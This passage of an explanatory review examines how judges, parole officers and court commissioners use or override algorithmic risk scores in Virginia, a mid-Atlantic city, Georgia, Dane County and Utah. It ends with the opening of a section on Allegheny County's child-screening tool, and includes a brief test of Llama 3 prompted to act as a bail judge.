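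The score predicts reoffending only slightly better than chance. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it ranks the reoffender as riskier 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A machine-learning model that Stevenson and Doleac built from richer data reached 59 percent. They attribute the low figures partly to the pool of defendants, since people convicted of similar minor felonies are hard to tell apart.

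### Leniency toward the young

Judges departed from the score most for young defendants. Among people with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants. In the draft, they were six to seven percentage points more likely to receive diversion, whether or not the tool recommended it.

Part of this may come from how the score was built. A 22-year-old and a 40-year-old can have the same total only if the older person makes up 13 points through other risk factors, such as a longer record. A judge who ignored age would then tend to give the younger person a shorter sentence. Comparing people with the same guideline sentence, which already reflects the offence and the record, removes much of this problem but perhaps not all. Before the tool arrived, though, eligible defendants under 23 were already about six percentage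 points less likely than eligible defendants overall to go to jail or prison.

After Virginia adopted risk scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration still rose by about four percentage points and their sentences grew by about 12 percent, both relative to older defendants. Older defendants' sentences hardly changed.

White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to fall below the cutoff than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Courts also gave Black defendants sentences about 12 percent longer than white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. However, Stevenson and Doleac find no detectable change in racial disparities statewide after adoption, probably because sentencing was already unequal without the tool. The draft does report an increase among the half of judges whose decisions changed most at the cutoff, with sentences for Black defendants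 rising by about 17 percent relative to those for white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac treat that result only as a warning sign, since those judges may differ from others in many ways.

### Use of the score declined

In the draft, the gap in sentences at the cutoff was widest in the tool's first two years. It was already narrower in the two-year window that began a year later, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk people whom judges diverted also gradually fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the published article for the same pattern of early use and later neglect.

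Judges may have decided that the score was not useful, or stopped noticing it after the training sessions ended. But the tool also changed. In July 2004 the commission raised the cutoff by three points, which put slightly riskier people into the low-risk group. Judges might then have diverted a smaller share of that group even if their habits had not changed.

### Simulating strict adherence

Stevenson and Doleac also estimate what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. For people who had risk scores, they substitute simulated sentences for the real ones and rerun the same before-and-after comparison. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes the published article's main result as a "sharp decrease" in incarceration, a "small increase in recidivism" and longer relative sentences for the young.

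The answer depends on what strict adherence means, because the recommendation was vague. "Alternative punishment" for someone facing prison could be probation or a shorter jail term, and the tool gave no advice at all about people above the cutoff. The appendix therefore tries four versions:

| Low-risk people facing prison | People above the cutoff | Change in incarceration, all eligible | Under-23s relative to older defendants | Black defendants relative to others |
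|---|---|---|---|---|
| No custody | Actual sentence | −19 points | +12 points | +3 points |
| 12 months in jail | Actual sentence | −7 points | +8 points | 0 points |
| 12 months in jail | Average sentence for their score and guidelines | +5 points | +11 points | −2 points |
| No custody | Average sentence for their score and guidelines | −7 points | +16 points | +1 point |

In all four versions, low-risk people facing only jail receive no custody. The two versions that use average sentences come out 12 points higher than their counterparts, probably because they count everyone above the cutoff as incarcerated. A group's average sentence is above zero even when some people in the group went free.

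The result for young defendants is the most consistent. They do worse relative to older defendants in every version, though their incarceration rate does not always rise. About 27 percent of eligible defendants were under 23, which implies that in the first version their incarceration rate would have fallen by roughly 10 points, compared with about 23 points for older defendants. With judges free to decide, it actually rose by about four points. Judges' discretion kept the gap between young and old smaller than strict adherence would have, but in the first version young defendants would have been better off if judges had followed every recommendation.

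None of the table's changes in incarceration for Black defendants is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the first version also reports significantly longer sentences for them relative to other defendants. The draft's own simulation had produced a relative rise in incarceration of 3.7 points.

The observed effects come from sentences that courts imposed. The simulation changes the sentences but holds everything else constant, including who pleads guilty and to what. If a low score guaranteed freedom, prosecutors could respond by bringing charges that made a defendant ineligible, and officials would have more reason to manipulate the worksheet. A prediction about recidivism is even weaker, because nobody can observe what people in prison would have done outside it. The draft makes no such prediction and describes such inferences as highly speculative. The standard errors on the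 simulated incarceration figures are about one point, but they don't account for any of these problems, and the choice of version alone changes the result by 24 points.

### Is leniency toward the young a mistake?

Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, on the view that young people are more impulsive and less to blame, and that many grow out of crime. Because people under 23 reoffend more, this leniency would be an error if sentencing were meant only to prevent crime, but sentencing law has other purposes. The risk score counts youth against defendants and leaves out blame, which is an instance of what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem.

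Sentencing records do not show which view the judges held, because a judge who knows that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and accepts the risk gives the same sentence as one who underestimates it. Stevenson and Doleac favour the explanation that judges knowingly accepted the risk, and point out that even the judges who responded most to the score continued to treat young defendants leniently. If they are right, earlier studies that counted such decisions as prediction errors overstated how much an algorithm could improve on judges.

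But an aim is not legitimate just because judges consistently override the scores to pursue it. The same records show that judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score, and no accepted purpose of sentencing justifies that. Leniency toward the young is easier to defend because it has support in statute. Every state has separate juvenile courts, and some have special provisions for young adults.

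Judges can correct for how the score treats age only if they know about it. The cover sheet showed only a tick or no tick, not the 13 points for being under 30. In a survey described in the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018), only 29 percent of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with the tool. According to the same article, Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin warn that judges may unknowingly treat youth as a reason for more blame. Removing age from the score would prevent this, but the score would lose one of its best predictors.

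## A mid-Atlantic city: do bail judges improve on the algorithm they override?

Sentencing in Virginia serves several lawful purposes, so a judge there may have good reason to depart from an accurate risk score. Bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic city have less room to depart from one. The law directs them to release most people before trial and to consider facts about a defendant only if they bear on the risk of pretrial misconduct, which is a missed court date or an arrest for a new offence. Courts record both, so researchers can test whether overrides serve that single aim. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) ran this test in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard between October 2016 and March 2020. The 2025 journal version has the same main findings.

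### Hearings, recommendations and overrides

The city began giving judges risk scores in the mid-2000s. In the version that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judge receives a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. The tool recommends detaining anyone with a new-arrest score of 6, about 16 percent of defendants, and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

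The report also contains facts that the scores leave out, such as the defendant's race and gender, a description of the charges and whether they are homeless. In about 8 percent of cases, a pretrial officer adds a recommendation to depart from the algorithm, nearly always towards detention. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing starts. The defendant then appears by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes.

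The release rate falls by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes from release to detain. The new-arrest score changes from 5 to 6 at the same point, so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

The override rates NBER reported come from this city. Judges detained 12 percent of the people the tool recommended releasing (3,784 people) and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining (3,142 people). Overall, they overrode the tool in 18 percent of cases.

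These counts do not always reflect what the judge intended. Angelova and colleagues count people as released if they left jail at any point before their case ended, and as detained otherwise, even if they stayed only because they could not afford bail. About 82 percent of the people released against a recommendation to detain had paid money bail. Some judges may have set an amount that they expected to keep the person in jail, in which case the release counts as an override only because the defendant found the money.

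The court runs day and night. A core group of judges works the daytime shifts, and other judges cover nights, weekends and holidays. Defendants may differ between shifts, so Angelova and colleagues adjust for the shift and the period in which each case arose. After adjusting, they find no clear sign that lenient and strict judges received different kinds of defendants, although the evidence is weaker for defendants recommended for detention.

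### How the method works

A judge may override the algorithm to release more or fewer people overall, or because the judge disagrees with it about which people are risky. To measure only the disagreement about risk, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, they compare that judge with an algorithm that releases the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

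Let R be the share of defendants a judge releases, and M the share of those released who commit misconduct. Let A be the misconduct rate if the court released the same share, R, in order of score. The effect of the judge's discretion is then:

Δ = M − A

A positive Δ means the judge does worse than the algorithm. A judge who ranks people exactly as the algorithm does has a Δ of zero, however lenient or strict the judge is.

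Court records show M but not A, because judges detained some of the people with low scores, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem. The solution extends an existing method. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) explains that method using a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases almost everyone. If that judge received a representative mix of cases, misconduct among the people released would show the average risk of all defendants. Where no such judge exists, researchers can estimate this average by extending the trend in misconduct across real judges to a release rate of 100 percent.

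Suppose 80 percent of all defendants score at or below a cutoff. One judge releases 80 percent of this low-score group, and 12 percent of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90 percent of the group, and 13 percent of those released commit misconduct. The misconduct rate rises by one percentage point for every ten-point increase in the release rate, so a straight line through the two judges' rates reaches 14 percent if the whole group were released. An algorithm that released only this group would release 80 percent of all defendants and have a misconduct rate of 14 percent. If a third judge also releases 80 percent of all defendants but has a misconduct rate of 16 percent, that judge's Δ is 2 percentage points.

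Angelova and colleagues fit such a line through all 62 judges and repeat the exercise at nine cutoffs. Five of the results are:

| Share of all defendants at or below the cutoff | Estimated misconduct rate if the court released them all |
|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 84.5% (everyone the tool recommends releasing) | 13.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 14.7% |

They then join the nine results with straight lines to estimate A at any release rate. The judges together released 82.8 percent of defendants, and at that rate A is about 13.5 percent. The misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 15.9 percent, or 2.4 percentage points higher.

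Individual judges' results are noisy because some heard only a few hundred cases or fewer. In the uncorrected estimates, 76 percent of judges had a positive Δ. Angelova and colleagues correct for the noise by assuming that the judges' true values follow a bell curve, which raises the share to 90 percent. It rises because chance spreads out the uncorrected estimates, making some judges who are slightly worse than the algorithm appear to be better.

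### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

Ninety percent of judges (standard error 6 points) did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and 10 percent did better. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), or about 20 more people committing misconduct per 1,000 defendants, with the same number in jail. The Dane County trial measured something different, which may explain why its results appear to conflict with these.

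The overrides show how this could happen. Of the people whom judges released against a recommendation to detain, 29 percent committed misconduct, compared with 14 percent of those released in line with a recommendation. A wish to release more people would not explain this extra risk, because judges also detained an even larger number of people with lower scores.

The algorithm was fairly simple and added up points for facts such as age and prior arrests. Angelova and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on the same facts. The misconduct rate under the model was 0.4 percentage points lower on average than under the original algorithm, and about 95 percent of judges did worse than the model.

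The study also reports that 69 percent of judges did worse than chance, meaning that the estimated misconduct rate among the defendants they released was higher than if they had released people at random. Random release would give a rate of about 14.7 percent at any release rate, because it would draw from all defendants alike.

This finding is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It also implies, surprisingly, that the people judges detained were less risky than those they released. If 147 of every 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct when released, and 132 of the 828 whom judges released did so, then only about 15 of the 172 detained people would have. That is a rate of 9 percent, compared with 16 percent among released people. But if the true population figure were 16.7 percent instead of 14.7, which is within the usual margin of error, the rate among detained people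 would be about 20 percent, higher than among released people, as one would expect.

### What the better judges did differently

The 10 percent figure is an estimate of the share of judges who beat the algorithm, and it doesn't identify individual judges. To study what sets better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues call a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90 percent. This looser definition, which can include judges who probably do worse, classifies 19 judges as high-skill and 43 as low-skill.

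The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the same cases determined both each judge's group and the group's measured performance. But the differences are not all luck, since among 54 judges with enough cases to split in two, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second. A judge whose predicted gap was one point larger had an actual gap about 0.7 points larger (standard error 0.3).

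High-skill judges did not override less often. Angelova and colleagues also found no clear relationship between skill and experience, gender, race, party registration, a law degree or past work as a prosecutor. Former police officers did worse. Relative to the algorithm, misconduct rates among their defendants were about 2.5 percentage points higher than among other judges' defendants (standard error 0.7). This result needs confirmation elsewhere because the study tested eight characteristics with only 62 judges.

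High-skill and low-skill judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those inputs alone, and both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, probably because the two groups used other information differently.

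*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) defends overrides on similar grounds, arguing that a person may need to depart from a formula when its data contain errors or a case has unusual facts. The city's records only partly show which facts helped. Low-skill judges were much less likely to release people with an out-of-state address, although such an address does little to predict misconduct. But adding details like this from the report to the models explains only about 0.8 points of the 5-point difference between the groups, even though judges usually decided from the same report.

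High-skill judges may have had better results partly because of the conditions they set for release. At the same risk score, they were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision, 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, and 10 points less likely to set money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, these judges may have had better results without being better at predicting who was risky. The study's measure of skill cannot separate better prediction from the effects of supervision and treatment.

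Low-skill judges also reacted more to other defendants' cases. Angelova and colleagues looked at what happened after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the groups falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across all judges, the release rate recovered by the fourth shift, which suggests a temporary reaction rather than a lasting change in how judges viewed risk.

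### Effects by race

Angelova and colleagues also compare release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They estimate that about two-thirds of judges produced a larger racial gap than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and the rest produced a smaller one.

They report that judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness, though the evidence depends on how skill is measured. Judges with smaller racial gaps were more likely to be in the high-skill group. But the relationship disappears when the analysis uses each judge's difference from the algorithm instead of sorting judges into two groups.

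After a violent case, judges' release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by 0.7 points for white defendants, the latter too small a change to distinguish from zero. In a survey that 28 of the judges completed, low-skill judges also reported giving more weight to demographic facts, especially race, when setting money bail.

A judge with a smaller racial gap than an algorithm may still be unfair, because the algorithm may discriminate too. Arnold and colleagues tested a machine-learning model on New York City cases. It recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, although its training data did not include race.

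### How much depends on the extrapolation

Based on the records alone, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero, if everyone they detained would have committed misconduct if released, to 98 percent, if none of those detainees would have. The study's conclusion depends on the extrapolation used to narrow this range.

The extrapolation for the full population is short, because the most lenient judges released over 95 percent of defendants. At lower score cutoffs, at least one judge usually released everyone. Angelova and colleagues therefore extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, then made the best and worst possible assumptions about the remaining defendants. Between 87 and 90 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

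Other changes to the analysis affect the comparison with chance far more than the comparison with the algorithm:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
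| Violent new arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| White defendants only | 92% | 86% |
| Non-white defendants only | 80% | 44% |
| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |

Most judges did worse than the algorithm in every version, but most did worse than chance in only some of them. One reason is that estimating how chance would perform requires the misconduct rate for all defendants, including those with high scores, whom judges detained most often. At typical release rates, the comparison with the algorithm relies mainly on defendants with lower scores, most of whom judges released.

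Unlike simpler comparisons of strict and lenient judges, the method does not require judges to agree on who is risky. If the judges in this city had agreed, misconduct would have risen with the release rate. It did not, and judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates, so they evidently ranked defendants differently.

The method does require the average relationship between release and misconduct rates to continue up to the point where every defendant is released. This could fail if the most lenient judges were also the most skilled. Their low misconduct rates would pull the extrapolated line down, making the algorithm look safer than it is. Angelova and colleagues find high-skill judges across the whole range of release rates, which is reassuring, but they used the same extrapolation to identify those judges.

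Researchers have since applied the method to caseworkers in Swedish employment offices.

### Did the judges have other aims?

The study treats a judge as someone who ranks defendants by risk and releases everyone below a fixed limit. A judge who ranks people well but is strict one week and lenient the next would still do worse than the algorithm, because some risky people would go free in the lenient week while safer people stayed in jail in the strict one. The reaction to violent cases suggests this happened. Such inconsistency is a drawback of human discretion, but a court could reduce it without improving judges' predictions.

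Judges may also care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. But low-skill judges do no better when the analysis counts only violent arrests, which suggests they are not accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence. The result barely changes when Angelova and colleagues weight each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, with 91 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

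They also checked whether judges were favouring particular groups for reasons the law does not allow. Within groups defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. These checks cannot rule out aims that cut across the groups. A judge who fears blame might detain anyone whose release would look bad in a newspaper, whatever the risk. That judge would fail the city's legal test without misjudging anyone's risk, so better training in prediction would not help.

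Angelova and colleagues treat money bail as a way of deciding who stays in jail, and cite research that found it had no effect on misconduct after release. Albright's Kentucky study, however, suggests that some people miss court because they have no money at stake. If that is also true in this city, the misconduct rates partly reflect the conditions judges set, as well as whom they release.

### Parole officers in Georgia

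*Striking a Balance*, an October 2023 draft by Assamidanov and Powell, reaches a more favourable conclusion about overrides, but with a weaker design. It examines people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Powell worked for the state agency that supervises parolees.

The tool scored people's risk from 1 to 10 and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8 and specialized for 9 and 10. Parole officers could choose a different level. Assamidanov and Powell look at 8,352 people with scores next to a cutoff (5, 6, 8 or 9). Officers gave 1,254 of them stricter supervision than the tool recommended and gave 941 lighter supervision.

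Within three years, police had rearrested 55 percent of the people whom officers moved to a stricter level, compared with 62 percent of those who stayed at the recommended level. After adjustment for recorded differences between the groups, stricter overrides were associated with a rearrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, and lighter overrides with no significant change. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' discretion can reduce reoffending and save resources.

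The draft describes the assignment of officers to parolees as random, but its analysis does not use that randomness. A study like the one of bail judges would compare parolees whose officers tended to override with those whose officers rarely did. The draft's equations contain no information about officers. They compare parolees who received an override with those who did not, and officers chose who received one.

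Assamidanov and Powell acknowledge this problem but argue that it makes their estimate cautious, because officers presumably chose stricter supervision for people they thought more likely to reoffend, and those people should have had more arrests. The records give reason to doubt this. The people officers moved up had more violent histories, but they were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for property and drug offences, which may make rearrest less likely. Adjusting for criminal history shrinks the estimated benefit from 8.0 to 6.0 points, and unrecorded differences could account for more of the benefit.

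Even a sound estimate would not show that officers chose the right people. In the bail study, a good override identifies someone whose risk the score gets wrong, but in Georgia an override also changes how closely an officer supervises the person. If closer supervision reduces rearrests for everyone, raising people's supervision level at random would reduce them too. To show that officers' judgment helped, a study would have to find that stricter supervision reduced rearrests more for the people they selected than it would have for others with the same score.

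## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomized trial of showing judges the score

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the court risk scores in a randomly chosen half of cases. The other half show how judges decided without the scores, which the study in the mid-Atlantic city could not show because every judge there saw them. Ben-Michael and colleagues use interim data on 1,891 first arrests, from about 40 percent of the cases enrolled. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the full results after two years of follow-up.

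### The tool and the hearing

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about an arrested person's age, current charge and criminal history. It does not use race or gender. Its scores for missed court dates and new arrests run from 1 to 6, and its violence score is a yes-or-no flag. The county sets the formula for the recommendation on bail and supervision.

Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe the hearings. A court commissioner, whom Ben-Michael and colleagues call a judge, decides each case in three to seven minutes. A prosecutor and a public defender speak, usually about the charges and the person's record and ties to the county, so the commissioner hears much of the information the tool uses and some that it leaves out. Wisconsin law allows cash bail only in the amount needed to make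 sure the person returns to court, so commissioners concentrate on the risk that the person won't return.

In the half of cases with access to the tool, staff gave the commissioner and both lawyers a printout of the scores and recommendation. Any effect on decisions may therefore have come partly through the lawyers' arguments.

PBS Wisconsin reported on one such hearing in May 2018. A man faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The commissioner called the decision a "close call" and followed the recommendation of a signature bond, which lets a person leave without paying. The man returned to court two months later with no new crimes on record. That outcome cannot show whether the tool helped, because the commissioner might have released him anyway.

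### Decisions moved toward the recommendation

The 5.6-point rise in agreement among commissioners who saw the printout has a 95 percent interval of about 1.7 to 9.5 points. The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' preprint show where decisions changed:

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail without the printout | Cash bail with the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
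| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

With the printout, commissioners required cash more often when the tool recommended it and less often when it did not. The two changes cancelled out, so the groups with and without the printout each had 705 signature bonds, which require no upfront cash.

Commissioners who saw the printout still overrode 48 percent of recommendations for cash bail and 11 percent of those for a signature bond. Override rates in the mid-Atlantic city were similar.

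The full trial showed a similar change. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, commissioners gave signature bonds in 45 percent of cases with the printout and 58 percent without it. Greater use of cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. Greiner and colleagues also found, in the first year's data, that the type and amount of bail varied less among cases with the printout.

### Whether the decisions became more accurate

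Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A missed risk is a signature bond followed by misconduct, which means a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent arrest, depending on the analysis. A needless cash bail is one imposed on someone who would not have committed misconduct on a signature bond. A needless cash bail is weighted ℓ times as heavily as a missed risk.

Because randomization makes the two groups alike, each extra signature bond for someone who would have behaved well means one fewer needless cash bail. The effect of the printout on total error is therefore:

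change in error = change in F − ℓ × change in S

F is the share of all cases in which the judge set a signature bond and the defendant then committed misconduct, and S is the share of all cases in which the judge set a signature bond and the defendant did not. The court records show both, so the trial identifies this difference exactly, apart from sampling error.

Both groups received 705 signature bonds, so better choices by commissioners would have meant less misconduct among the 705 people who received them. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, or in the two combined with equal weight, for any of the three outcomes. They also found no significant evidence that the printout made commissioners better at choosing which recommendations to override.

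They then searched for a rule for when to show the printout. For new arrests, the best rule they found was to show it only when both numerical scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. That rule would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the printout.

### Comparing commissioners with the tool alone

The trial can give only a range for how commissioners' decisions compare with the tool's recommendations alone. In the 943 cases without the printout, commissioners gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail, and the records show what those people did next. But commissioners also required cash from 89 people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on one.

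Suppose police rearrested 50 of the 195, and k of the 89 would have been rearrested on a signature bond. Following the tool in every case would add 145 needless cash bails and remove 89 − k, a net increase of 56 + k. Missed risks would change by k − 50. Since k can be anything from 0 to 89, needless cash bails would rise by 56 to 145, while missed risks could fall by as many as 50 or rise by as many as 39.

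For all three outcomes, the tool alone would have produced substantially more needless cash bail than commissioners did, while the difference in missed risks was generally not significant. Data from the trial's second group narrow the ranges somewhat, because commissioners with the printout more often gave signature bonds when the tool recommended them.

In the example, the total change in error is k − 50 + ℓ(56 + k). Even if k is zero, the best case for the tool, commissioners do better whenever ℓ is above about 0.89. After allowing for sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues report these thresholds for preferring commissioners without the printout to the tool alone:

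| Outcome | Commissioners preferred when ℓ is at least |
|---|---|
| Missed court date | 1.63 |
| New violent arrest | 0.35 |

Someone should therefore prefer the commissioners if they think a needless cash bail is twice as bad as a missed court date (ℓ = 2) or half as bad as a violent arrest (ℓ = 0.5). Below the thresholds, the data are inconclusive. According to the preprint's introduction, the tool alone had a significantly higher error rate for missed court dates, but the threshold of 1.63 implies that the difference from unaided commissioners is not significant when both errors count equally.

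The tool alone was not preferable at any value of ℓ from 0.01 to 100. This is weaker evidence against the tool than it appears, because the method could not have shown the tool to be better. The method has to allow for the possibility, however unlikely, that all 89 people in the example would have been rearrested, in which case the tool makes more errors at every value of ℓ.

The comparison also depends on where the county set its cutoffs. The tool recommended cash bail in 36 percent of cases, and commissioners required it in about 25 percent. A harsher rule tends to produce more needless cash bail even if it ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, and found that most judges did worse than the algorithm. The two results are compatible because Dane County's formula may have been too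 strict even if its scores ranked people better than commissioners did. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not test this possibility.

### A language model as the judge

The same method can evaluate any rule that produces a decision from the recorded facts. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to evaluate Llama 3, an open language model. They told the model to act as a Dane County judge, described the risks of needless detention and of misconduct, and gave it the facts that the PSA uses. It had to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail and give a reason.

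Llama 3 was also harsher than the commissioners. It produced substantially more needless cash bail for every outcome and in every group by race and gender, with generally no significant difference in missed risks. The test used one 2024 model and one prompt. The model did not receive the police account of the incident, the lawyers' arguments, or any instruction on how much worse one error was than the other. The result is weak evidence of how a current model with the full file would perform.

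### What the null results rule out

The interim data cannot rule out a small gain in accuracy. With about 945 cases in each group, a simple comparison of error rates has a margin of error of roughly five to seven percentage points, depending on the outcome. Adjusting for defendants' characteristics may reduce that a little. If the printout changed 5.6 percent of decisions and 60 percent of those changes were improvements, the error rate would fall by 1.1 points, a gain that a trial of this size would almost certainly fail to detect.

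The full trial's estimates of outcomes are more precise. New criminal activity followed 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it. If the trial enrolled people at a steady rate, it had around 5,000 cases, which implies a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points on the difference. The printout is therefore unlikely to have reduced new criminal activity by more than about 1.5 points. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

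They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. That comparison includes only people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended. If the riskiest people with high scores stayed in jail, the scores would look less informative than they were. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, in which the tools rated a person who went on to misbehave as riskier than one who did not 64 to 73 percent of the time.

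The other explanation is that bail itself seldom changes what people do. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another, which is close to Albright's figure of 6.5 percent for missed court dates under automatic release in Kentucky. If the printout changed 5.6 percent of decisions, and those cases were typical, it would have changed the behaviour of about three people in every 1,000. No trial of this size could detect that, and a more accurate score would not help much.

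### Learning, supervision and a single county

The same commissioners decided cases with and without the printout for two and a half years. If they learned to anticipate the scores, the trial understates the tool's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues use only first arrests, so a commissioner could not remember someone's score from an earlier arrest in the study. They also cite earlier evidence that printouts in previous cases did not affect later decisions. But gradual learning would affect both groups alike, so it is hard to detect without commissioners who never saw the tool. The 13-point gap among people with a score of 5 shows that learning did not erase the difference between the groups.

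The tool could also affect defendants' behaviour through supervision, without changing the bail decision. When a commissioner referred someone to the county's pretrial office without naming a level of supervision, the office used the tool's recommended level in cases with the printout and its own judgment in the others. The overall comparison of outcomes is still fair, because it measures the effect of everything that came with the printout, but the calculation of errors is less reliable because it assumes that the printout affected behaviour only through bail.

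The county held one session of these hearings each weekday, so few commissioners took part. The standard errors account for chance differences between cases, but not for the possibility that other commissioners would respond differently. The commissioners were also unusually well informed, with a prepared lawyer on each side, and a score may add more when the judge has less information.

Without waiting for the trial's results, the county planned to print the assessment for every eligible person in custody from 3 January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

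### The Utah trial and the triage score

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from a related trial in four Utah counties, which gives some idea of how far the results generalize. Utah judges made the initial decision alone from a file, without a hearing or lawyers. The tool recommended release without bail in about two-thirds of cases, but judges granted it in only 18 percent of cases when they were not shown the PSA and 24 percent when they were.

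In Utah, agreement with the recommendation rose from 42 to 48 percent, almost the same increase as in Dane County. But when Utah judges had disagreed with the tool, they had mostly been stricter than it was, so following it more often meant releasing more people.

The paper's main contribution is a triage score, which would estimate what happens under each decision available to the court. A risk score predicts what a person will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Suppose two people each have a 30 percent chance of rearrest if released, and cash bail would lower the chance to 10 percent for the first and leave it at 30 percent for the second. Their risk scores are the same, but the court has a crime-prevention reason to require cash only from the first. A triage score would show this difference, so the court could weigh the benefit of bail against its drawbacks.

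In 2023, Imai, Jiang and others published an earlier study of the Dane County interim data that sorted people in a similar way. In safe cases, no misconduct would occur under either decision. In preventable cases, only the stricter decision would avoid it, and in risky cases, misconduct would occur either way. The study examined how the printout changed decisions for each type. Nobody can see both outcomes for the same person, so the analysis needed stronger assumptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided them by considering only what people would do on a signature bond.

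Imai and colleagues return to these types and add people whom cash bail would make more likely to reoffend. They assign penalties to cash bail and to new crimes, plus an additional penalty, called regret, whenever the person would have stayed out of trouble under the other decision. Requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well without it therefore incurs regret even if no misconduct follows. The preferred arrangement depends on the values chosen. As the penalty for cash bail rises, the results increasingly favour showing judges the PSA, while other combinations of values leave the choice unclear. They do not build a triage score that a court could use.

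The method assumes that the researchers have all the information that both influenced the judge and predicts behaviour. They obtained the Utah files, including the officers' written accounts of the arrests, which makes the assumption more plausible than usual. But judges could also search criminal records online, and the assumption fails if they found something there that isn't in the data. The assumption would be even harder to defend in Dane County, where commissioners see the defendant and hear from two lawyers.

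## Child protection: which reports of harm to investigate

A child protection agency often starts with only a phone call from a teacher, doctor, police officer or relative who suspects that someone is abusing or neglecting a child. Within minutes, workers must decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending an investigator to the home, or "screen it out". Agencies in the United States handle about four million such calls a year (Grimon and Mills 2025, *Better Together?*). An investigation may find a child in danger, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong.

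Many agencies now give the workers who screen reports a risk score based on the family's records. Most of these scores come without a recommendation, so researchers can't count how often workers override one. Instead, they compare decisions, and later harm to children, with and without the score.

### Allegheny County: racial gaps before and after the tool

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses county records on everyone named in a report, including earlier child protection, court and jail records, but not race. For each child, it estimates the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The worker who screens the call sees only the highest score in the household, on a scale from 1 to 20.

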